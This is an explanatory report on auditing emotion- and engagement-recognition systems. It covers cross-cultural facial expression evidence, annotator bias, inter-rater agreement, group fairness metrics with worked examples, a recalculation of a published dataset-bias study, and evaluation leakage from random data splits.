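Barrett and colleagues reviewed evidence on the faces people make when they feel an emotion. In one meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the correlation between the strength of the expected expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31, and ranged from 0.06 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes. A Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, supposedly signals real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one. All eight in the first study were interacting with other people when they did.

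Most studies also don't report how often people make the expected face when they don't have the emotion. Without that figure, nobody can calculate what share of scowls come from people who aren't angry. But these studies mostly measured emotion by self-report or by assuming what the stimulus would make people feel, so poor measurement of emotion, rather than uninformative faces, may explain some of the weak correlation.

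The largest study supporting shared patterns is Cowen and Keltner's *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020). A neural network trained for the study labelled expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries, and other networks identified the context, such as a wedding or a practical joke. The study then measured how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 world regions, and compared the patterns between regions. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) reports that 70% of the associations were shared and up to 30% varied. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

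English-speaking raters in India supplied all the labels used to train the expression network, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. They gave 273,599 ratings to 186,744 clips, fewer than 1.5 per clip, so disagreement between raters is hard to measure. The network then applied these raters' reading of faces worldwide. The study therefore provides good evidence that similar-looking faces occur in similar situations, but it can't show whether people in Brazil or Japan would also call a given face "triumph". Cowen told Scientific American that the team does not claim to infer what anybody feels. Cowen and Prasad report that the network performed consistently across demographic groups, but they tested it against other human labels, so the test would miss any bias that the two sets of labels share.

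*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem. Its 5,833 participants in six countries imitated expressions from photographs and rated them in their own languages on 48 emotions and mental states.

### What the dispute means for pooling data

Cowen's evidence concerns when facial expressions occur, and Barrett's concerns how much an expression reveals about a feeling, so the two sides contradict each other less than it may seem. People all over the world can smile at weddings even if many of the smiling guests are bored. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that machine learning has not settled the argument.

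Cowen's results support pooling videos from several countries to teach a model to recognise facial movements, because similar movements turn up in similar situations. The case for pooling emotion labels is weaker. Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022) found in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* that face databases from different countries differ in the facial movements they contain for the same emotion. Elfenbein and Ambady's results suggest that annotators from outside a participant's culture will add errors even when they do much better than chance. It is safer to record where participants and annotators come from, and then test whether a pooled model does better than separate ones.

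None of these studies tested whether observers can recognise engagement in a lesson. Engagement has no agreed facial expression, so evidence that smiles are similar across cultures only weakly supports using one culture's engagement labels in another.

### Posed and spontaneous faces

Early emotion datasets consist of faces that people posed on request. A posed face shows what someone believes an emotion looks like, so "angry" may be the right label for the performance but provide no information about anger. Conclusions drawn from posed expressions can reverse for spontaneous ones. Cong and colleagues cite their earlier finding that raters recognised negative emotions better than positive ones when the expressions were posed, and worse when they were spontaneous.

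Researchers later turned to the internet for more natural pictures. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined samples from two datasets collected from the web. They judged 46.5% of 381 AffectNet photographs and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB photographs to be posed. These percentages don't estimate the share of posed pictures in the full datasets, because the samples contained equal numbers of each emotion, while happy faces dominate both datasets.

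The judgements about which expressions were posed are also uncertain. Khan and Stinson counted a smile as posed if the cheeks weren't raised. They counted other expressions as posed if the person was a recognisable actor, appeared against a plain background, or looked straight at the camera under strong artificial light. But Barrett and colleagues note that people can deliberately produce a smile with raised cheeks (a Duchenne smile) when they aren't happy, and someone photographed against a plain background can be genuinely surprised. The audit does show that "in the wild" collections contain many stock photographs and film stills.

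This affects student software too. The AffectNet model that Khan and Stinson tested comes from a paper on classifying emotions and engagement in online learning, and students who watch a lecture alone rarely pose their expressions.

### When the face changes the label

Annotators may give the same expression different labels depending on whose face it is. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used facial movements to separate differences in expression from differences in labelling. They found significant bias in how women's and men's faces were labelled in many expression datasets, especially for happiness and anger. Some of the association between women and happy faces in AffectNet may therefore come from its annotators.

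Race and group membership can also affect how people judge emotions. People usually categorise happy faces faster than angry or sad ones. *Intergroup processes and the happy face advantage* reports seven experiments in which this advantage was reliable for faces from the participants' own group, but not always for faces from other groups. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* cites a meta-analysis in which raters judged the emotions of their own group as more intense. If engagement works the same way, annotators from another group could rank students correctly and still rate them all one level too low.

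Khan and Stinson looked for racial bias in two models, one trained on each of their datasets. They ran the models on FairFace photographs and inspected a sample of faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. In this sample, 23.4% of the people annotators saw as white were smiling, compared with 33% of those seen as Black and 35.6% of those seen as East Asian. Neutral faces made up 32.7% of the white group and 51.2% of the Black group.

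These percentages are not error rates, and part of the gap could arise without bias. Suppose that in both groups, a model wrongly labels 5% of smiling faces as negative and also labels 25% of the other faces as negative. If 600 of 1,000 people in the first group are smiling, the model labels 30 smiling faces and 100 others as negative, so 23% of the faces labeled negative are smiling. If 800 of 1,000 people in the second group are smiling, it labels 40 smiling faces and 50 others as negative, and the share is 44%. A better test would be to calculate the share of all smiling faces in each group that the model labels as negative.

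The audit also couldn't determine whether the annotators caused the problem. Only 4% of the sampled training photographs showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to compare the labels on these photographs with those on the rest. Biased labels, scarce examples or both could have caused the models' errors.

### How to audit the labels

If the university with the webcam detector wants to offer its recorded lectures through a partner university abroad, it should collect clips of students at both universities, recruit raters from both, and have every rater label all the clips. The Dutch and Chinese results show that when a study tests only one group of raters or one set of faces, a difference in how easy the clips are to label can be mistaken for a cultural effect.

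Raters should know the partner university's classrooms, and sharing the students' ethnicity is a poor substitute. *Cultural in-group advantage*, a study of 234 African American, European American, African and European students, sometimes found an in-group advantage by culture, and less often by race.

All raters need the same view of each clip and the same definitions, checked by bilingual speakers. They should not see each other's answers or a model's suggestions. Subramanya and colleagues showed participants a model's engagement scores and let them correct the scores. When the researchers falsely said the model had a poor record, participants raised the scores, even though the model's predictions had not changed.

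The team then calculates agreement between raters from the same university and between raters from different ones. It should report the raw percentage as well as Cohen's kappa, because kappa also depends on how common each label is. It should also ask the filmed students, soon after each clip, how engaged they were. To look for annotator bias, it can select clips of women and men with similar facial movements and compare their labels. Software can help find such clips, but a person should check them, because Barrett and colleagues report that the accuracy of programs that detect facial movements fell below 83% on everyday images.

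Finally, the team should publish every rater's label along with the rater's university, because cleaning the data can remove the disagreement an auditor needs to see. Zhao and colleagues recruited 29 university students and staff as annotators. They kept only the 93.5% of clips for which the majority's choice from a list of five labels matched its choice between "engaged" and "distracted". On those clips, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.832. This agreement is high, but it covers only university students and staff and excludes the clips with inconsistent labels. Dropping workers who disagree with a gold standard, as the DAiSEE team did, carries a similar risk if all the experts who set the standard share one culture.

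### High agreement among the wrong people

In a hypothetical example, two raters from the home university and two from the partner university label the same 100 clips from the partner university. Each home rater marks 40 clips as disengaged, and each partner rater marks 20.

| Raters compared | Both say disengaged | Both say engaged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home raters | 38 | 58 | 96% | 0.92 |
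| Two partner raters | 18 | 78 | 96% | 0.88 |
| One home and one partner rater (any pair) | 18 | 58 | 76% | 0.45 |

Kappa for a mixed pair is only 0.45, because chance would produce 56% agreement. With only its own raters, the university would have reported a kappa of 0.92 and probably considered the labels excellent.

A model that perfectly reproduced one home rater's labels would flag 40 clips as disengaged. A partner rater would call only 18 of those disengaged, so the model's precision would be 0.45 when measured against the partner's labels.

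Both home raters call the student disengaged in 20 clips where both partner raters call the student engaged. Suppose the student is looking down and writing in most of these clips. If the students say they were following the lecture in 16 of the 20, the partner raters are probably right about this behaviour. If the self-reports split evenly, the team should mark these clips as uncertain instead of choosing a side.

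Adding raters from only one university would make the disagreement between universities harder to see. The average kappa over all six pairs of raters is 0.60. With eight home raters in total, all labeling like the first two, and two partner raters, the average over all 45 pairs would rise to 0.75, even though raters from the two universities would disagree as much as before. A majority vote would then label all 20 disputed clips "disengaged".

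The team should also count the students in the disputed clips. If all 20 clips show the same two people, the team needs to film more students before drawing conclusions about the partner university.

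## Comparing a model's errors between groups

Once the university trusts its labels, it can check whether the webcam detector's output differs from them more often for some groups of students than for others. Researchers compare errors between groups in several ways, and a detector can pass one test and fail another badly.

### Six measures applied to one detector

Suppose the university tests the detector on one clip from each student in two groups of 100, and 30 students in each group are disengaged. The detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 in group A, and a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 in group B.

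| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged and flagged (true positives, TP) | 24 | 18 |
| Disengaged and missed (false negatives, FN) | 6 | 12 |
| Engaged but flagged (false positives, FP) | 7 | 14 |
| Engaged and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 63 | 56 |

| Measure | Formula | Harm it can reveal | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / all students, equal in every group | One group gets more flags, and whatever follows from them | 0.31 and 0.32, nearly equal |
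| Equal opportunity | Recall, TP / (TP + FN), equal in every group | Students who need help go unnoticed more often in one group | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| Equalised odds | Recall and false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), both equal | The same, plus more false alarms in one group | Gaps of 20 and 10 points |
| Treatment equality | FN / FP, equal in every group | The system tolerates misses in one group and false alarms in another | 6/7 and 12/14, exactly equal |
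| Subgroup gap | Highest minus lowest group error rate, (FN + FP) / all students | One group gets a much worse service than another | 0.26 − 0.13 = 0.13 |
| Worst-group error | Highest group error rate | The system is too unreliable for some group, whatever the gap | 0.26 |

An audit that used only demographic parity and treatment equality would pass this detector, although the detector makes twice as many mistakes in group B as in group A. Parity nearly holds because the extra false alarms in group B offset the extra disengaged students the detector misses there. Treatment equality holds because both kinds of error are twice as common in group B. Precision is also lower in group B, where 18 of 32 flags are correct (0.56), compared with 24 of 31 in group A (0.77).

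Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* to replace demographic parity. They point out that a bank could satisfy parity by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as it lent to the same share of each group. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, tested four models on video frames of people with shoulder pain. Pain was visible in 23.2% of the women's frames and 11.5% of the men's, so a detector that made no mistakes would have had a parity gap of 11.7 points. The four models had gaps of 11.8 to 13.0 points, nearly all of which came from this difference in the frames rather than from the models' errors.

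Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, define treatment equality, and suggest that the ratio of false negatives to false positives can show whether a system treats one kind of mistake as more costly for men than for women. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) objects that they never state which principle the measure should serve. It can certainly mislead. The pain model with the best treatment equality had 94 false negatives and 130 false positives for men, and 106 and 146 for women, which gives ratios of 0.72 and 0.73. Yet it found 91% of the women's pain frames and only 83% of the men's. Another of the models had the smallest gap in accuracy, 0.3 points, and the largest gap in recall, 9.1 points. Most frames showed no pain, so the missed ones hardly affected its accuracy. (The same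 25 people appear in the training and test sets, so none of these figures apply to new patients.)

### Choosing a measure

When groups differ in how common the outcome is, as they usually do, no detector can satisfy every measure except in trivial cases. Berk and colleagues imagine a program that predicts who will fail on parole. Its predictions are wrong for 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed, among both women and men, so it satisfies equalised odds. But half of the women fail and two-thirds of the men do, so 40% of its predictions of failure are wrong for women and only 25% for men.

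The university should choose which measure to compare between groups based on what happens after the model flags a student. If the student gets a hint or a message from a tutor, missing someone who needs help is the worse mistake, so the university should compare recall. If the flag goes to the lecturer or affects a mark, false alarms do more damage, so it should compare false-positive rates.

*Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (Cock, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) describes models that predict which students will need help. The researchers accepted some unnecessary offers of support to avoid missing students at risk. In an educational game, 51% of the players were boys and 48% were girls, but the model missed 70% of the boys who needed help and 53% of the girls who did. The rates varied a lot between test folds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but nearly equal numbers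 of boys and girls didn't guarantee equal recall. The larger group isn't always better served, either. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) found its largest bias scores against men, although the dataset had more recordings of men.

There is no agreed limit for an acceptable gap. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a facial emotion model with 68% accuracy and a gap of 7.85 points between its best and worst groups, and calls this acceptable. A gap that size may be acceptable for a music recommender but too large for an exam monitor. A model can also have no gap and still be useless. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for four levels of engagement. At the two lowest levels, the original model scored 0 for both men and women, so it had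 no gap but never correctly identified a disengaged student of either sex. Reporting the worst group's error alongside the gap would reveal this kind of failure.

### Several emotions and continuous ratings

With more than two labels, auditors usually score one emotion at a time against all the others. This one-versus-rest method gives each emotion its own recall, false-positive rate and gap between groups. The group with the better score can change from label to label. The classroom model's F1 was 0.68 for men and 0.46 for women at the second-highest level, but 0.28 for men and 0.50 for women at the highest.

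An auditor can average the gaps or report only the largest. An average can hide a serious failure on one emotion, while the largest of seven gaps is more likely to be due to chance, especially if it belongs to a rare emotion. One-versus-rest scores also make it hard to tell which emotions the model confuses. If a model labels one group's sad faces as angry, sadness recall for that group falls by the same amount as if it had labeled them neutral. The false-positive rate for anger also rises, but only slightly if sad faces are a small share of the faces that aren't angry. The full table of true and predicted emotions for each group is worth publishing because it shows these confusions directly.

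For ratings on a scale, the subgroup gap is usually the difference in average error. In *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), software predicted people's scores on a cognitive test from their speech. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 2.39 for multilingual speakers and 1.50 for monolingual ones. The study's classifier also wrongly labelled 33% of healthy multilingual speakers as impaired, compared with 13% of healthy monolingual speakers.

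Mean absolute error doesn't show whether a model's ratings are too high or too low. Suppose an engagement model rates half of group A 0.5 points too high and the other half 0.5 points too low, but rates everyone in group B 0.5 points too low. Both groups have a mean absolute error of 0.5, but if a tutor contacts every student with a predicted rating below 3, the tutor will contact too many students in group B. The university should therefore also compare the groups' mean signed error, in which errors above and below the true rating cancel out, at each true level of engagement. Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalised odds for continuous scores is similar. It requires that scores not depend on the group among people with the same true outcome.

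### Four face datasets

*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) applied many of these measures to facial expression recognition. The researchers audited four datasets of photographs taken outside laboratories (AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB) and trained seven models on them. The labels were neutral and the six basic emotions, and software estimated each person's age, gender and race. Across the four datasets, about 70% of the faces were happy or neutral, 62% belonged to men and 59% to white people.

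Hosseini and colleagues scored each dataset from 0 (no bias) to 100 on seven metrics, for age, gender and race, and averaged the scores into one number. The last two rows of the table below are recalculated from their published scores.

| Metric | What it measures | RAF-DB | Fer2013 | ExpW | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | Difference in the mix of emotions between groups | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
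| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The same, in units of information | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Normalised Shannon entropy | Unevenness of emotions within groups | 6.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Normalised label skewness | Lopsidedness of emotions within groups | 52.4 | 37.4 | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| Concentration index | Dominance of a few emotions within groups | 12.4 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Normalised mutual information | How much the group reveals about the emotion | 55.8 | 50.4 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
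| Conditional-entropy bias index | The same, with every group counted equally | 78.8 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| **Published average** | | 30.1 | 27.9 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Average without the last two metrics | | 15.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Average also without skewness | | 5.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that AffectNet is the most biased dataset, Fer2013 the least, and race the most biased attribute.

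They also looked for non-demographic differences between the datasets. A model trained to predict which dataset a photograph came from did well on all of them except RAF-DB, which it tended to confuse with ExpW and AffectNet. Lighting, resolution and cropping evidently distinguish the others.

In another experiment, they trained an expression model on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. When they left out ExpW, accuracy was 59.0% on validation photographs from the training datasets and 44.0% on ExpW. When they left out AffectNet, accuracy was 57.0% on the validation photographs and 45.9% on AffectNet. Accuracy was about the same on RAF-DB (60.1%) as on the validation photographs (59.0%), and it was higher on Fer2013 (71.2%) than on the validation photographs (54.1%).

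It is hard to tell from this experiment which datasets are biased. In their methods section, Hosseini and colleagues treat low accuracy on the excluded dataset as a sign of bias, which would point to ExpW and AffectNet. In their discussion, they attribute the low accuracy to the datasets used for training, and conclude that RAF-DB and Fer2013 have more inherent bias. That puts Fer2013 near the top for bias, although it came last in the composite ranking. They acknowledge that some datasets may simply contain faces that are easier to classify. The experiment does show that a model's accuracy on familiar datasets is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new one.

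### Recalculating the dataset scores

The table's high gender scores for mutual information (26 to 33) and the conditional-entropy index (62 to 65) are hard to believe. Jensen–Shannon divergence is close to zero when groups have nearly the same mix of emotions. Knowing someone's group can then reveal little about their expression, so mutual information must also be close to zero. Before scaling, divergence and mutual information are identical for two groups of equal size. The published divergences for gender are only 0.4 to 1.1. The printed formula divides by the number of emotions, but even multiplying by seven to undo that gives only about 3 to 8.

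Hosseini and colleagues publish the share of photographs with each combination of gender and emotion, pooled over the four datasets, so anyone can check the calculation. Using natural logarithms, the entropy of the emotion labels, H(Y), is 1.52 overall, 1.36 among women and 1.59 among men. Weighted by the numbers of women and men, the average within the two groups is 1.50. Knowing a person's gender therefore reduces the uncertainty about their expression by 0.02. The printed formula for normalised mutual information is

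I(Y; A) / √(H(Y) × H(A)),

where I(Y; A) is this reduction and H(A), the entropy of gender, is 0.66. The result is 0.02 / √(1.52 × 0.66) = 0.02, or 2 on the published scale.

The conditional-entropy index is the average over groups of 1 − H(Y|a) / H(Y), where H(Y|a) is the entropy within group a and negative values count as zero. Women contribute 1 − 1.36/1.52 = 0.11 and men contribute 0, so the index is about 5 out of 100. Pooling the datasets can't explain the difference from the published 62 to 65, because the divergences are also small within each dataset. Gender and expression are linked in these data (Cramér's V is 0.20), but much less strongly than the published scores imply.

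The scores for race are even less plausible. An index of about 90 would mean that knowing people's race removes, on average, nine-tenths of the uncertainty about their expression. But in the pooled data, 43% of white faces are happy and 26% neutral, compared with 39% and 27% of Asian faces. Either the calculations or the printed formulas must be wrong.

This undermines the composite score, because the two doubtful metrics make up about two-thirds of it for every dataset. Without them, RAF-DB becomes the most biased dataset, and race is no longer the most biased attribute in any of the four datasets. Label skewness then makes up more than half of the remaining score. Removing it as well makes Fer2013 the most biased dataset and AffectNet the least, which reverses their positions in the full score.

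The average would still have problems if the two metrics were corrected. A metric that ranges from 37 to 55 outweighs one that ranges from 1.2 to 1.3. Skewness, entropy and concentration also measure how unevenly emotions occur within each group, so a dataset in which 80% of women and 80% of men are happy would score as biased even though the two groups are the same. None of the seven metrics shows whether the groups have equal shares of the photographs. Reporting the counts and a few separate metrics would be better than ranking datasets by a single number.

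### Seven models

Hosseini and colleagues calculated four fairness measures for each model, using the one-versus-rest method. They kept the largest gap among the seven emotions, then averaged these gaps across the measures and across age, gender and race. The last column below shows the result recalculated without treatment equality.

| Model | Mean accuracy across emotions (%) | Published bias score | Without treatment equality |
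|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 59.2 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| CLIP | 47.5 | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| MobileNet | 57.3 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| POSTER | 62.4 | 15.5 | 11.4 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7 | 15.4 | 11.5 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1 | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| ResNet | 54.7 | 14.6 | 10.7 |

POSTER and CEPrompt, which are specialised for facial expressions, are the most accurate models but not the least biased. This supports Hosseini and colleagues' warning that high accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness. The exact bias ranking is much less meaningful, because four models score within 0.3 points of each other. The ranking also depends on treatment equality, a ratio with no upper limit that makes up 43% to 53% of each model's score. Without it, CLIP replaces ViT as the most biased model.

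The equalised-odds scores don't fit the definition either. CLIP's recall for disgust differs by 7.4 points between women and men, but its published equalised-odds gap for disgust is 0.1. Equalised odds compares both recall and false-positive rates between groups, so the gap should be at least 7.4 if it is the larger of the two differences, and at least 3.7 if it is their average. Demographic parity has a different flaw, described by Hardt and colleagues: even a perfect model shows a gap when the true rates differ between groups. In the pooled data, 53% of women's faces and 35% of men's are happy, so a perfect model would have a gap of 18 points on photographs with this mix. The seven models had gaps of 14 to 16.

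Hosseini and colleagues attribute part of the bias to the models' architecture, and find less of it in ResNet and XceptionNet than in the transformer-based ViT and CLIP. But they trained some models in full for 30 epochs and fine-tuned others for five, so the effect of architecture is hard to isolate. In Green and colleagues' pain study, a ViT model had the smallest recall gap of the four models.

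The recall gaps are probably the most useful result. In every model, the largest gap between racial groups was 19 to 27 points, usually for surprise or fear. The largest gaps were 10 to 15 points by gender and 6 to 10 by age. The small age gaps are weak evidence that the models work equally well for children or older people, because the software estimated that 98% of the faces were between 16 and 53 years old.

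### Groups that students name themselves

An audit can only find gaps between the groups it compares. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, 2025) asked middle-school students in a small US city to answer "Who am I?" twenty times, and built the groups from their answers. Some answers mentioned gender, race or nationality. Others described what kind of learner the student was ("good at math"), how they treated people ("kind") or how capable they felt ("smart").

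The researchers then tested four detectors that infer boredom, confusion, concentration and frustration from the logs of a maths program. In the final analysis of 95 students, they flagged any difference of at least 0.1 between two groups in AUROC or weighted F1 score. The confusion detector had an AUROC of 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, for students who named a particular West African nationality, and 0.66 for students who named another race or nationality. An audit with a single "Black" category would have merged these West African students with Caribbean students and others, and might have missed the problem.

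Nasiar and colleagues found the most differences in learner identity, and suggest that affect detectors may be most biased along lines other than the usual demographic categories. They flagged differences in 13 of 48 comparisons for learner identity, 4 of 24 for gender, 3 of 24 for race, 3 of 8 for how students treat people, and none of 8 for how capable they felt. However, only ten students had a negative learner identity and only ten had a neutral one, and 12 of the 13 differences involve at least one of these groups. The frustration detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for students with a negative identity, but observers recorded frustration only 42 times among all 163 students, an average of about three times for every ten students. Comparing the two larger groups, students with a positive identity and those who didn't mention the subject, produced one flagged difference out of eight.

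These results are a good reason to test learner identity in a bigger sample, which is how Nasiar and colleagues say such differences should be used, but they don't establish that it matters more than gender or race. Only 34 students mentioned being a boy or a girl when answering the open question, while 149 didn't, so the "not reported" group must contain many boys and girls. The open question can show which identities students find important, but if the university wants an error rate for girls, it also has to ask students their gender directly.

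### Combinations of attributes

A detector can pass on gender and age separately and still fail for older women. Suppose it is tested on 400 students:

| Error rate | Under 30 | 30 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women and 100 men in each age group | | | |
| Women | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Men | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The gap is zero by gender and by age, but 20 points between the four groups that combine gender and age. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) discusses this as "fairness gerrymandering".

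In the best-known real case, recounted in *Fairpriori* (2024), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from faces. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Averages by skin tone or gender alone would have made this gap look smaller. A gap can also reverse within a subgroup. In *Intersectional Divergence* (2025), a model that predicted reoffending risk scores had larger errors for white people than for others overall, but smaller errors for white men than for other men. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports the accuracy of facial expression recognition for combinations of gender and race, so readers can check for such reversals.

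Recording conditions can matter as much as a second demographic attribute. *CIFA* (2026), a framework for auditing face analysis, combines demographic groups with contextual ones and searches for the combination with the worst results. For the webcam detector, the worst combination might be dark-skinned students in dim rooms, even if the detector works well for dark-skinned students in bright rooms and light-skinned students in dim ones.

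The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Hosseini and colleagues' four age bands, two genders and six racial categories make 48 groups, or 336 cells once each group is divided by emotion, and a large share of their photographs falls into eight cells. In a campus dataset, most cells would be empty. The university should therefore choose a few combinations in advance, based on how the detector might fail, and treat problems found by searching other combinations as unconfirmed until it has checked them on new students.

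## What a test inside one institution can show

An error rate applies only to new data that resemble the test data, so before comparing groups, the university has to decide which clips to keep out of training. It can hold out random clips, every clip of some students, or every clip of some students watching a lecture that the training set doesn't contain. Scores usually fall from each option to the next, sometimes to the level of random guessing.

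| Test clips | What they share with the training clips | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | Students, lecture, recording session | How well the detector fills gaps in recordings it has already seen |
| Known students in a later session | Students | Performance for students who have already supplied labelled data |
| Unseen students, same lecture | Lecture | Performance for similar students watching this lecture |
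| Unseen students, unseen lecture | Room, equipment, annotators, institution | Performance for similar students watching other lectures |

### Random clips

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a model tested on people it had never seen would be right about half the time. But if each person supplies ten recordings and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, the model learns that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it gets every test recording right by recognising the person.

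Saeb and colleagues found the same effect in phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities. When they split the recordings at random, the error was 2%, whether they used two people or 30. When they tested the model on unseen people, the error was 27% after training on one person and about 7% after training on 29. In a simulation, the two kinds of test differed most with few participants, who are easier to tell apart, so small campus datasets are especially vulnerable to this effect. They also reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and almost half had split their recordings at random.

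Speech models can lose far more accuracy on new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven emotion models from five published papers on each of three datasets, which had 4, 10 and 24 speakers. All 21 combinations of model and dataset lost between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points of accuracy when tested on speakers who were not in the training data. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 25.0%, while random guessing among the seven emotions would score 14.3%.

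Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute these losses to models memorising speakers, but other causes probably contributed. The worst loss was on the dataset with four speakers, where holding out one for testing and another for validation left the model only two voices to learn from. Some of the original teams had also copied their recordings and shifted the pitch or added noise before splitting the data, so versions of the same sentence ended up in both training and test sets. Still, one model's score fell from 80.4% to 49.6% on another dataset with 107 speakers, where too few voices is a less likely explanation.

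Deleting overlapping clips doesn't fix a random split, because even two clips a minute apart share a student's clothes, posture and lighting. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports that models for detecting depression from speech could still use speakers' identities after the overlap between segments was removed. In *CoupleFlow* (2026), which uses brain waves to identify which voice someone is listening to, testing the model on parts of the same trials it was trained on inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points.

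*Sneaky emotions* (Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva, 2023) tested how a model's accuracy changes when its training set includes other data from the people it is tested on. The model and the size of the test set stayed the same, and only the amount of that data varied. The study used DEAP, a dataset of brain waves (EEG) from 32 people who watched 40 music videos and rated their own feelings. When training included no data from the test people, the model correctly told positive from negative feelings about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy reached 86% in one version of the test when training included four-fifths of those people's data outside the test set.

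Researchers still publish scores from random splits. *DAH-Net* (Karim, Bala and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.19% accuracy on a random fifth of 2,479 EEG segments and describes this as strong generalisation, although its abstract acknowledges that the model has not yet been tested on unseen people. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the 99% comes from recognising emotion.

### Unseen people

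Holding out whole students removes this shortcut, but the score then depends on which students the team holds out. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising physical activity, warns that this dependence is strong when a small dataset has one fixed test group. Cross-validation makes better use of 40 students. The university trains on 30 and tests on the other ten, and does this four times with a different ten each time, so that every student is tested once.

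Testing on one student at a time would leave more data for training, but it can produce meaningless scores. For example, recall for disengagement can't be calculated for a student who is never disengaged. Leng and colleagues held out groups of their 16 participants instead, because some never used the whole rating scale.

Test data can also influence a model without entering its training set. Each pass through the training data produces a slightly different version of the model, and researchers save these versions, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. If they choose it by its test score, they favour a checkpoint that did well on those particular people partly by chance.

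Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of such a gain carries over to trials not used to choose the checkpoint. Choosing among 80 checkpoints instead of five raised one model's accuracy by 6.24 points on the trials used to choose. On other trials from the same session, accuracy changed by −1.24 points, with a 95% interval from −2.67 to 0.26. In a second experiment, with training and test data from separate sessions, the same model gained 8.06 points on the trials used to choose and 4.47 on others. Some of the gain in the second experiment therefore carried over, but obtaining it required labels from the test session, which the university won't have for new students.

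According to *PriorNet*, most results for engagement models on EngageNet come from the validation set, because the test labels are hidden. That set has 11 people. If a team also used those 11 people to choose its checkpoint, its score in published rankings would probably be too high.

A test on students whose data was kept out of training predicts the model's error for new people if researchers recruited participants at random from the target population, as *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out. The 40 students in the webcam study volunteered, so a good result may not hold for classmates who would have refused to be filmed.

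### Unseen people watching unseen material

All 40 students watched the same lecture. Suppose most of them stopped following during a tedious derivation on a white slide, which also lit up their faces. A detector could learn that a bright face means disengagement. It could then do well on ten unseen students watching the same lecture but fail on a different lecture.

A stricter test holds out people and material together. *Feature Selection for Continuous within- and Cross-User EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* calls this leave-one-person-and-movie-out and suggests that few researchers use it because it lowers their scores so much.

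Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Experiment Setting for Cross-subject Emotion Recognition*, trained models on data from 31 DEAP participants watching half of the videos, then tested them on the remaining participant watching either the same half or the other half. The models predicted how excited people were better when the videos were the same, but predicted how pleasant they felt almost equally well either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that the same video can please one person and annoy another, in which case recognising the video would help little in predicting how pleasant someone felt.

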